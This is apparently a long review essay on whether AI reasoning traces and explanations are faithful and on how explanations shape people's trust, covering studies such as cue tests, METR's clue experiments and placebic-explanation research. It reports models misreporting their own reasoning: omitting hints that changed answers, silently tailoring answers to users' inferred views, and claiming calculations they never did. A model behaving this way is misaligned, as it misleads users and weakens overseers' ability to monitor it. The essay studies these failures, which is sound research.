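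Young interprets the gap as models "systematically" suppressing what they have recognised, but a keyword count is limited evidence for that. The prompt asked for a choice among four options, and a short answer wouldn't normally list what influenced it. But the reason for the omission makes little difference to the reader. The main companies show a summary instead of the trace, so what the reader learns depends on whether the summary keeps the trace's mention of the influence, which neither study measured.

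Both studies put the hint in the question itself. Chatbots increasingly read a user's emails, notes and browsing history, which can also influence their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They planted signs of the user's political or ethical leanings, either in her message or in material that a software tool returned to the model. Some signs were short, explicit summaries of her views, while others were raw emails or browsing records from which the model had to infer them.

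Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. The trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. The share of all answers that follow the preference without such a statement is then

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision).

If half of all answers follow the preference and 80 percent of the traces for those answers record the decision to do so, silent tailoring occurs in 10 percent of all answers. If only 20 percent of those traces record it, the rate is 40 percent, although the answers are just as slanted.

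In all 15 models, reasoning traces recorded the decision to side with the user less often when the user's preference came through a tool than when the same words appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often. The absolute rates are less certain than these comparisons because some answers may have matched the user's preference for other reasons, leaving no decision to record.

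So if the chatbot had learned the applicant's brother's opinion from an email in her inbox, he would probably have been even less likely to appear in its trace. She would also have had less reason to suspect his influence, because she would not have brought him up.

### What a missing hint proves

A reasoning trace, which researchers call a "chain of thought" (CoT), is incomplete if it omits the brother's opinion, but the interest-rate comparison in it isn't necessarily made up. The chatbot may have compared the rates and found the two options close, and the brother's opinion may then have decided between them. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the cue test confuses leaving something out with making something up. They point out that a model's computation is spread over many parts working at once, so any account of it in sentences has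 to leave things out.

Researchers repeated the cue test on three small models, and at least 80 percent of the reasoning traces failed it. They then gave the failed traces other tests. In one, they replaced the trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the trace had contributed to it. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the failed traces passed this test, and in one setting up to 60 percent did. In another test, they made the model unlearn single reasoning steps. For one model, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step that mattered to the answer.

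These results are good evidence that traces can affect answers, but they are less reassuring for someone who wants to know why she got the answer she did. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a trace can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. The hint might affect which arguments the model writes down, and those arguments might then lead to the hinted answer. The applicant would then be reading reasons that did affect the answer, but she would not see what led the model to choose them.

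Their other main argument is that if a trace omits the hint only because it is short, some of the model's other attempts at the same question should mention it. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch of *k* would mention the hint, counting only responses that had switched to the hinted answer. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance came close to 90 percent in one model with batches of 16 but stayed below 50 percent in the other two. For hints hidden in question metadata or in visual markers, larger batches barely raised the chance.

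The measure is generous because only one of 16 traces has to mention the hint. If each trace has a one in ten chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. A chatbot user normally sees one response, which in this example would omit the hint nine times out of ten. The result still suggests that the model can disclose the hint's influence, which is useful for developers to know.

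The cue test is also limited by its artificial prompts, since ordinary conversations don't contain planted cues. Even a trace that mentions a planted cue, such as the reference to a professor, might misdescribe the rest of how the chatbot reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in responses to ordinary prompts and found some, but at relatively low rates.

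The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that traces are not sufficient for trustworthy interpretation without further checks, but they want to keep using them for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. The two sides differ mainly on how much leaving out a hint counts against a trace. For a user, the omission should count heavily when the missing item changed the answer, as in the cue test.

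### A method the model did not use

The clearest example of a model giving a false account of its reasoning concerns addition. It comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes research on the internal activity of one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, trace how these patterns influence one another, and alter them to see what changes. For instance, when the model was working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they replaced its pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

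Claude uses two parallel processes to add 36 and 59. One estimates roughly how large the sum is, and the other works out its last digit exactly. Since 6 plus 9 ends in 5, an estimate in the low or middle nineties leaves only 95. But if someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic during training, so its explanations need not match its calculations.

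Independent research supports half of this account, that a language model can add without using the schoolbook method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three other models and concluded that they represent numbers along a helix, a spiral like a coiled spring, and add by manipulating positions on it. This method also differs from the one Anthropic described for Claude.

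The account of carrying the 1 is a justification written after the answer, so it is little evidence about traces. Anthropic also examined some traces. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its trace matched its internal steps. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. The trace then presents steps chosen to fit the answer as a derivation of it, which goes further than leaving something out.

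These are selected examples, and Anthropic acknowledges that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Finding no sign of a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding the backward steps. It also took a few hours of human work to understand a prompt of tens of words, so nobody could have routinely checked long traces this way.

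### Sarkar's "exoplanations"

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model generates the explanation by the same word-by-word prediction that produced the answer. In his view, a true explanation would have to draw on what produced the answer, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its internal activity. The model has no access to these when it writes, so its text can't reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they seem to describe.

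He thinks exoplanations can be useful. If a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula, an account of what the formula does is far more useful than an account of the neural network that wrote it. Similarly, carrying the 1 is a good way to check that 95 is right, even though Claude didn't find 95 that way. He objects to interfaces that present a justification to users who expect an explanation, which he considers a dark pattern.

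The argument is strong against claims about the model's inner workings and justifications written afterwards, but it seems too broad as a general rule. Some causes of an answer are in the conversation itself, where the model can still read them. If the applicant asks whether her brother's opinion made a difference, the model could correctly reply that it probably did, just as an outsider could infer from reading the exchange. The model wouldn't need access to its own internals to do this, but the applicant couldn't tell whether the reply was accurate.

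Sarkar extends the argument to cases where a user asks for the answer and the explanation in one prompt. The argument applies less well to reasoning traces, because the model writes the trace first and then uses it to produce the answer. A trace can still be false or incomplete, as the cosine example shows, but it is part of how the model reached its answer, and for some tasks it may be the most important part.

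### When a task needs written steps

A model can use a cue such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B" without writing out any reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the cue test is therefore a poor guide to harder reasoning. METR views the trace as a scratchpad, which should show the important steps when a model can't do a task without it.

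To test this, METR gave three models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, mathematics problems they could not solve, along with a clue to the answer. The problems were not multiple choice, so guessing was impractical and a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from obvious ones to ones that took several steps to decipher, and METR tested which of them a model could understand without writing anything.

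METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed to write out steps to use the clue. Only three of the traces plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue. Dhoot's *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* repeated a related experiment on 11 models and likewise found that they used hints without mentioning them mostly when the hints were simple.

Whether a reasoning trace counts as faithful depends on the definition used. Under METR's relaxed definition, a trace was faithful if it either showed every major step or acknowledged the clue. In an example METR made up, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the trace attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 to get 23. This trace counts as faithful because it shows every major step. A developer watching for misuse of clues would probably catch it, but a user who wanted to know where the answer came from would get a false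 explanation. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge from the problem, the trace and the answer whether a clue had influenced the answer. It correctly flagged 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and correctly left 96.2 percent of those without one unflagged. These rates are high, but the detector's usefulness would depend on how common the problem is. If one answer in 100 relied on a hidden clue, 10,000 answers would contain 100 such cases. The detector would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 other answers, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

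There are other reasons these results may not apply directly to a chatbot's users. The models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt to make the models use them, which may have made the clues more prominent in the traces. The detector also read the whole trace, which the main companies don't show. In 2026, Gema and colleagues used two models to detect answers tailored to a user's preferences. For the newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, reading the trace gave a detectable benefit only when the preference was in the user's message, not when it came through a tool.

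Something like this follows from METR's argument, since a model can lean towards a user's opinion without writing anything down. But if the applicant asks for the total cost of two loans with different fees and rates, and the model can't work it out without writing, the trace will probably show the steps. The trace is a much weaker guide to whether her brother's opinion, her postcode or the tone of her message affected the advice.

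### Source links

Links seem to avoid the problem because readers can check them. Sarkar counts the web references in Microsoft's Copilot as true explanations because they rely on mechanisms and authorities separate from the model. References that a model produces without looking anything up lack even this independence. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in well-known legal databases.

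A page that a chatbot links to may support the sentence next to the link even if the model didn't get the sentence from that page. Suppose the chatbot tells the applicant that a lender charges £40 for early repayment, and links to the lender's fee schedule. If the schedule gives the fee as £40, it is good evidence for the chatbot's claim. But the model might have produced the figure from its training data, or taken it from an old forum post, and the system might have found the matching page afterwards. In that case, the link would give the applicant a false idea of where the figure came from.

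Conversely, the model might read the fee schedule but misreport it. The link would then correctly identify the source of a wrong statement. This failure is the less deceptive of the two if the reader opens the page, because she will discover the error.

An audit of citations usually checks only whether the linked pages support a sample of the chatbot's sentences. Even if they all do, the audit doesn't show where the sentences came from. To test that, someone could apply the logic of the cue test by giving the system a copy of the fee schedule with £40 changed to £60 and asking again. If the chatbot now gives £60, the page affected the answer. If it still gives £40 and cites the altered page, the figure came from somewhere else. This test requires control over what the system retrieves, which a provider has but the applicant does not.

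A list of links can also leave out something that influenced the answer, as reasoning traces do. Gema and colleagues showed that models can follow preferences found in a user's emails or browsing history without mentioning this in their reasoning traces. They did not study links, but a chatbot that reads the applicant's inbox before recommending a loan might link only to public web pages. Each page could support the sentence beside it, and the list would still omit the inbox.

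How much this matters depends on what she wants to know. To find out what the lender charges, she needs only a page that supports the figure, however the model produced it. But if she wants to know why the chatbot recommended this lender over the others, a page confirming the fee isn't enough, because it can't show whether the fee affected the recommendation.

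## How an explanation raises a reader's confidence

A loan officer whose screen reads "high risk, because of late payments and heavy credit use" may feel surer about refusing the loan than if it read only "high risk". She may have good grounds, since she can compare the reasons with the applicant's file. But an explanation can also raise her confidence without giving her better grounds for it. The mere presence of a reason may reassure her or make her feel that she understands the model. The explanation's length or tone may impress her, or she may accept it because checking it takes too much effort.

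### Reasons with no content

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason even when it has no content. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in which a researcher asked 120 people who were about to use a library copying machine if they could go first. Some heard no reason, some heard that the researcher was in a rush, and some heard "because I have to make copies". The paper calls that last reason "placebic" because it contains no information, since everyone at a copying machine has to make copies. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed without a reason, 93 percent with the empty reason and 94 percent with the real one.

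The empty reason had no effect when the favour was bigger. With 20 pages to copy, 24 percent of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, while 42 percent agreed when they heard about the rush. The result for small favours also comes from groups of only about 15 people each, so the rise from 60 to 93 percent is a difference of five people.

The study has been cited far more often than it has been replicated. A statistics blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), reports 1,514 citations and points to a partial replication from the 1980s, Folkes (1985), *Mindlessness or mindfulness*. Experimenters in that replication made requests at copying machines, giving reasons other than those used in the original study. Among 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter did not want to wait than when the experimenter felt sick, so they were evidently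 listening to the reason. Two further studies in the paper did not reproduce the original pattern.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on software. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, which the app recommended for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

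Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but four people with empty explanations and four with real ones did. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who had read empty explanations and all ten who had read real ones. Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that these had made the algorithm's workings easier to understand.

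Eiband and colleagues conclude cautiously that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. But with groups of ten, a split as uneven as none against four would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. One promised users that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", although the reason it gave, that the algorithm had calculated it, was empty. People without explanations never read that promise. All four who chose the salad after reading empty explanations said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the reason did.

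A larger test found no benefit from empty explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age for someone to start drawing a US Social Security pension. After each choice, everyone saw the right answer. One group also read empty explanations, such as that starting at 70 would bring this person the most benefits. Another group read useful ones, such as that someone with a long lifespan should start later to get larger monthly payments.

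People were as satisfied with an AI agent that gave empty explanations as with one that gave useful ones, but people with empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice than people with none. In an unaided test afterwards, the choices of people who had received empty explanations were off by 3.05 years on average, compared with 2.87 for people with no explanations and 2.52 for people with useful ones. The study measured satisfaction rather than trust, and because everyone saw the right answers during practice, they needed less reason to believe them.

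Other results are mixed. Of the studies that Shymanski and colleagues summarise, one found that empty explanations made people agree more with an AI classifier, and another found that they raised trust only when readers thought a person had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it gave none. A thesis by Papenmeier likewise finds that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust. Merely giving a reason therefore seems to have a weak and unreliable effect, and the best evidence for it comes from situations where people had little to lose by complying.

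### The feeling of having understood

People overestimate how well they understand things even when nobody has explained anything to them. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how a device works. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the "illusion of explanatory depth". It was smaller for plain facts such as capital cities, perhaps because people can quickly tell whether they know a capital. With a zip, they can see the parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

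In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people reading AI explanations. They observed 40 people in supervised sessions and tested another 107 online. The participants, who had no technical training, saw Shapley attributions for individual predictions in a spreadsheet-like display and had to work out from these how the model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. In *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, Chromik (2021) treats this as a bias that explanation designers must allow for when users are not experts.

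Readers can easily go wrong when they generalize from explanations of single cases to the whole model. A loan officer who has read explanations of ten refusals, all listing late payments as a reason, may think she knows how the model treats late payments. But she hasn't seen the applicants who paid late and were approved anyway, so her general picture could be wrong even if all ten explanations are accurate.

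If people rate their own understanding lower after a test, they had overestimated it. This does not by itself show that the explanations caused the overestimate, because people also overrate their understanding of zips without being given an explanation. The answers from Eiband and colleagues' participants are more direct evidence that a text can create a feeling of understanding, since the empty explanations they read contained almost nothing to understand, though only ten people read them.

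### Numbers, length and tone

Readers can also gain confidence from features of an explanation that they notice without following its content. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) discusses a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in sentences, another only announced its actions, and the third displayed only Q-values, which are numerical estimates of how good each available move is. Q-values do not show why one move is better than another, and nobody told the viewers what the numbers were.

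Viewers with a background in AI understood the robot with the numbers least, but thought it more intelligent because they associated mathematics with logical thinking. Many also expected to act on the numbers later, although they could not have worked out from these Q-values why the robot had made a mistake. Viewers without a background in AI also saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence, but because they could not understand them.

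The researchers had included the numbers as a baseline for comparison, not to impress anyone. Ehsan and Riedl call such an effect an explainability pitfall, meaning a harm from an explanation that nobody anticipated or intended. A dark pattern requires intent, though a designer who knows about a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern. Designers are still responsible for pitfalls. Ehsan and Riedl argue that pitfalls often become visible only when people use an explanation, so designers have to look for them.

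The study is better evidence about viewers' impressions of the robots than about their reliance on them, because the viewers watched videos and could not control the robots. The remarks that Ehsan and Riedl quote are also mostly about intelligence rather than trust. Still, a refusal notice that attributes "50%" to late payments could have a similar effect on an applicant who does not know what the 50% is a share of.

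An explanation's length can also mislead. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people read a language model's answers with explanations and estimated how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A language model can write a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, whereas a long explanation from a human adviser may be a sign of effort or knowledge.

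Longer explanations do not always win more trust, however. The 2026 paper *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports tests of explanations from software agents whose design represents beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. Contrastive explanations, which cover only why the agent did one thing rather than another, led to higher trust than full ones. Because the system deserved trust, the full explanations made people too wary. The researchers suspect that these explanations were too long or too complex. Extra explanation may reassure a reader when it adds only a few sentences of fluent prose, but tire or confuse her when it covers all of an agent's reasoning.

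The effect of tone is harder to see because it may not appear in people's trust ratings. Park and colleagues had 800 people each read one AI judgement on a moral question, with its reasoning. The wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). People reported an error in 50.4 percent of the hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones. These averages seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for explanations with a missing step, which contained a real error.

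Average trust barely differed, at 2.56 out of 7 for hedged wording and 2.70 for both neutral and confident wording. Among people who read flawed explanations, those who missed the error rated their trust at 3.12 and those who spotted it at 1.99. Even if missing an error caused that entire gap, a drop of ten percentage points in the detection rate would raise average trust by only about 0.1. A confident tone could therefore stop many readers from noticing errors with almost no change in average trust scores.

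Readers may also prefer a form of explanation that helps them less than others would. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true, and let them request advice written in one of eight rhetorical forms. Accuracy improved most with advice that worked through a deduction step by step and advice that simply stated the key fact, but people preferred a form that offered plausible but tangential context. Each form was used for a different five claims, so differences between the claims may explain some of the results, and the researchers call the study exploratory.

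### When checking costs more than it saves

A loan officer with 60 applications to get through may accept an explanation without checking it because checking takes time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. In earlier experiments, explanations had often failed to reduce overreliance, and some researchers had blamed unavoidable biases in human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had not made checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

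In a simplified version of their argument, a person checks an answer when

chance that the answer is wrong × loss from accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking.

People decide whether to check an answer using their own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. Suppose the officer thinks that one answer in five is wrong, and that accepting a wrong one would cost her £10. Checking is then worth £2 to her. If checking takes £3 worth of effort without an explanation, she will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort to £1 will lead her to check, and should reduce overreliance. An explanation that cuts it only to £2.50 will not. If checking took only £1 worth of effort without an explanation, adding one would make little difference, because she would have checked anyway.

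Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze. The AI could explain its answer by highlighting a path, which people could follow to see whether it led to the exit. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes but did little in easy ones, where people could find the way themselves. The difficulty of the explanation and the payment for right answers also affected overreliance.

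Anyone who follows a highlighted path can confirm the answer, but most explanations don't let users do this. The loan officer can confirm from the file that an applicant paid late twice, but she can't tell from this whether two late payments justify the model's estimate of the risk. If explanations reduce overreliance by making answers easier to check, a list of factors will often fail to reduce it, even if the list is accurate and easy to read.

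The account also fits some of the evidence about empty reasons, length and tone. At the copying machine, people went along with an empty reason when they had to wait for five pages to be copied, but not when they had to wait for 20. On this account, readers check longer explanations less thoroughly because checking them takes more effort. In Park and colleagues' study, people reported errors in 69.0 percent of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3 percent of those with invented details. They did much worse with missing steps, which readers have to work out for themselves.

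The effect of tone is harder to explain by the effort of checking alone. Replacing "might" with "definitely" does not make an explanation take longer to check, yet people reported fewer errors. Viewers might not have questioned the robot's unlabelled numbers because they had no way to check them, but that does not explain why the numbers made the robot seem more intelligent.

Both results fit the cost account if confident wording and impressive numbers lower the reader's estimate of the chance of error. If the officer's estimate falls from one in five to one in 20, checking is worth only 50p to her, and she will skip even a check that takes £1 worth of effort. A false feeling of understanding could have the same effect. On this reading, the cost account works alongside the other explanations. It describes how people act on their estimate of the risk, and the others help explain why that estimate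 is too low.

A reader who feels sure of an answer may skip even an easy check, so reducing the effort of checking or raising the stakes may not be enough. This is one argument for interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer.

### Confidence from the answer alone

An AI answer can make people more confident even if it comes with little or no explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people declined 44 percent of the time without AI and 3 percent of the time when they could ask it for advice. In another, where the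 advice appeared automatically, the rates were 35 percent without AI and 1 percent with it.

An experiment with 812 people also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those with no money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. The paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", but by these figures it was about 2.6 times as high with AI as without. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), a news report on the study, presents this rise beside the fall from 44 to 3 percent, although the two results come from different experiments.

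People without AI said "I don't know" more often, and presumably gave low confidence ratings when they did, which may explain some of the gap. But they gave that answer to only 17 percent of the questions in this experiment. Even if those ratings had all been zero, the average for their remaining answers would have been about 36, less than half the average for people with AI.

The experiment also included groups who gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. People with money at stake relied on the AI less than those without, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. On average, they asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and they got 17 percent right instead of 10 percent. But their confidence was only slightly lower, at 73.5 compared with 75.9.

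The results of Marcoccia and colleagues show why a study of explanations needs a group that sees the same answer without one, though they cannot show what an explanation adds, because the study did not compare different explanations. Suppose people's confidence averages 30 when they work alone, 76 when they see an AI's answer, and 79 when they see the answer with an explanation. A researcher who compared only the first and last figures would attribute a 49-point increase to the explanation, when it had added three points. Eiband and colleagues recommend also including a group that sees an empty explanation, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any reason at all.

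The choice of comparison group can also change what a result appears to show about accuracy. In a trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations lowered the accuracy of the students' diagnoses. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement over a control group that received no explanations. Without the control group, the higher accuracy of students given correct explanations, compared with those given misleading ones, could have been mistaken for evidence that correct explanations helped.

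## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Explanations that make people more confident only when the system is right do no harm. The loan officer would benefit from a display that made her trust the model's good estimates more and its bad ones less. Much of the recent research starts from a discouraging result that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. As Palod and colleagues summarise it, explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later experiments with other tasks, other readers and explanations written by language models have had more mixed results.

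### Two acceptance rates

To judge a display, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept the system's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose the officer accepts 60 percent of the model's right estimates and 50 percent of its wrong ones when she sees only the estimates. With explanations, she accepts 75 percent of the right ones and 66 percent of the wrong ones. Both rates rose by about 15 points, which is what would happen if the explanations had simply made her more willing to accept any estimate. A lender who looked only at the right estimates would miss the rise in accepted errors and conclude that the explanations worked.

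Her overall accuracy would not show this. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, 58 percent of her judgements are correct without explanations and about 67 percent with them. If she had accepted every estimate without reading it, she would have scored 80 percent. When a system is right more often than wrong, almost anything that makes people accept more of its answers will improve their score.

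Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory. It assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how sound it is, that right answers make a somewhat better impression on average than wrong ones, and that she accepts every answer above some cut-off. A display may move the two sets of impressions further apart, which helps her, or it may only lower her cut-off. The distance between the two sets is called sensitivity, or d′:

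d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. Someone who accepts 69 percent of the right answers and 31 percent of the wrong ones has a d′ of about 1. The loan officer's d′ is 0.25 without explanations and 0.26 with them, so the explanations lowered her cut-off for accepting estimates but barely helped her tell right ones from wrong ones.

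### Exam problems too hard to check

Palod and colleagues designed their experiment so that participants would have to rely on what they were shown to judge an AI's answers. They used science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges and recruited high school graduates, who knew the subjects but could rarely solve problems this hard. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided justification, or a dual explanation, which argued both for and against the answer.

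The table gives the acceptance rates they report, with d′ calculated from them.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 0.16 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 0.57 |
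| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 0.54 |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell right from wrong. The full trace and the dual explanation helped by about the same amount. With the trace, people accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones as with the answer alone. With the dual explanation, they accepted about seven percentage points more of the right answers and seven fewer of the wrong ones, so their overall willingness to accept answers didn't change. The summary also left willingness close to the baseline, but its d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was lower.

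Which of the two is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A student checking homework loses little by accepting a wrong answer and might prefer the trace. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the dual explanation looks safer.

The abstract calls traces and one-sided justifications "persuasive but not informative", which is harsher than these figures warrant. If the trace had only made people more willing to accept answers, leaving d′ at 0.16, they would have accepted about 70 percent of the wrong answers while accepting 75 percent of the right ones, but they accepted only 54 percent of the wrong ones. By the same reasoning, people with the one-sided justification would have accepted about 69 percent of wrong answers instead of 58.

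The paper's results for its main measure, "false trust", also contradict its text. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. According to the introduction, traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased it compared with no explanation. But in the results table, it is 47.3 percent with no explanation and between 40.9 and 43.9 percent with the four displays. A footnote attributes the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge. False trust is a poor substitute for the separate rates at which people accept right and wrong answers, because it falls whenever people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones.

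None of the differences between displays is firmly established. An appendix compares each display only with the dual explanation, so it does not directly test the trace or the one-sided justification against the answer alone. People with dual explanations judged significantly more answers correctly than people with no explanation (p = .032) and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided justifications (p = .017). But they did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than people with no explanation (p = .156). In the appendix's simpler comparisons, which do not use a statistical model, the margins of error for both significant results include zero difference. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per display, each d′ in the table has a margin of error of roughly ±0.36, which is enough to cover most of the gaps between displays.

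After each judgement, people in the study also said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of answers, and 55.8 percent of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6 percent and were correct 66.7 percent of the time. These percentages imply that 49 of the 87 unhelpful traces came with wrong answers, compared with 51 of the 113 helpful ones. Finding a trace unhelpful may therefore have been a slight warning that the answer was wrong, but finding it helpful was little evidence either way. However, people gave this rating after deciding, so they may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

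The effect of the explanations also depended on what people already knew. Among those who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7 percent with the answer alone, 51.2 percent with the one-sided justification, and between 56.7 and 58.9 percent with the other three displays. Those who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation, at 80.0 percent, and much worse with the trace (63.6 percent) or the dual explanation (61.5 percent). The sample was small and these subgroups were smaller still, but it is plausible that arguments against a right answer make people who already know it doubt themselves.

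### Visual puzzles and legal questions

Whether explanations help may depend on the task. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on visual puzzles and one on questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. In each puzzle, university students chose which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered every puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text or a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after students saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.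 If the experiment had not measured accuracy before showing the explanation, the explanation would have seemed to raise accuracy by almost 12 points.

In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each attempted ten puzzles, six of which the AI got right. Students were right 24.6 percent of the time on their own and 53.5 percent when they saw the AI's answer. Accuracy was 55.0 percent when the answer came with a heatmap, 57.0 percent with a text explanation, and 60.5 percent with the model's probabilities for all eight options. With the text explanation, students chose the AI's answer 84.2 percent of the time when it was right, and found the right answer 16.2 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. With the probabilities, they chose the AI's answer less often when it was right (75.8 percent) but found the right answer more often when it was wrong (37.5 percent).

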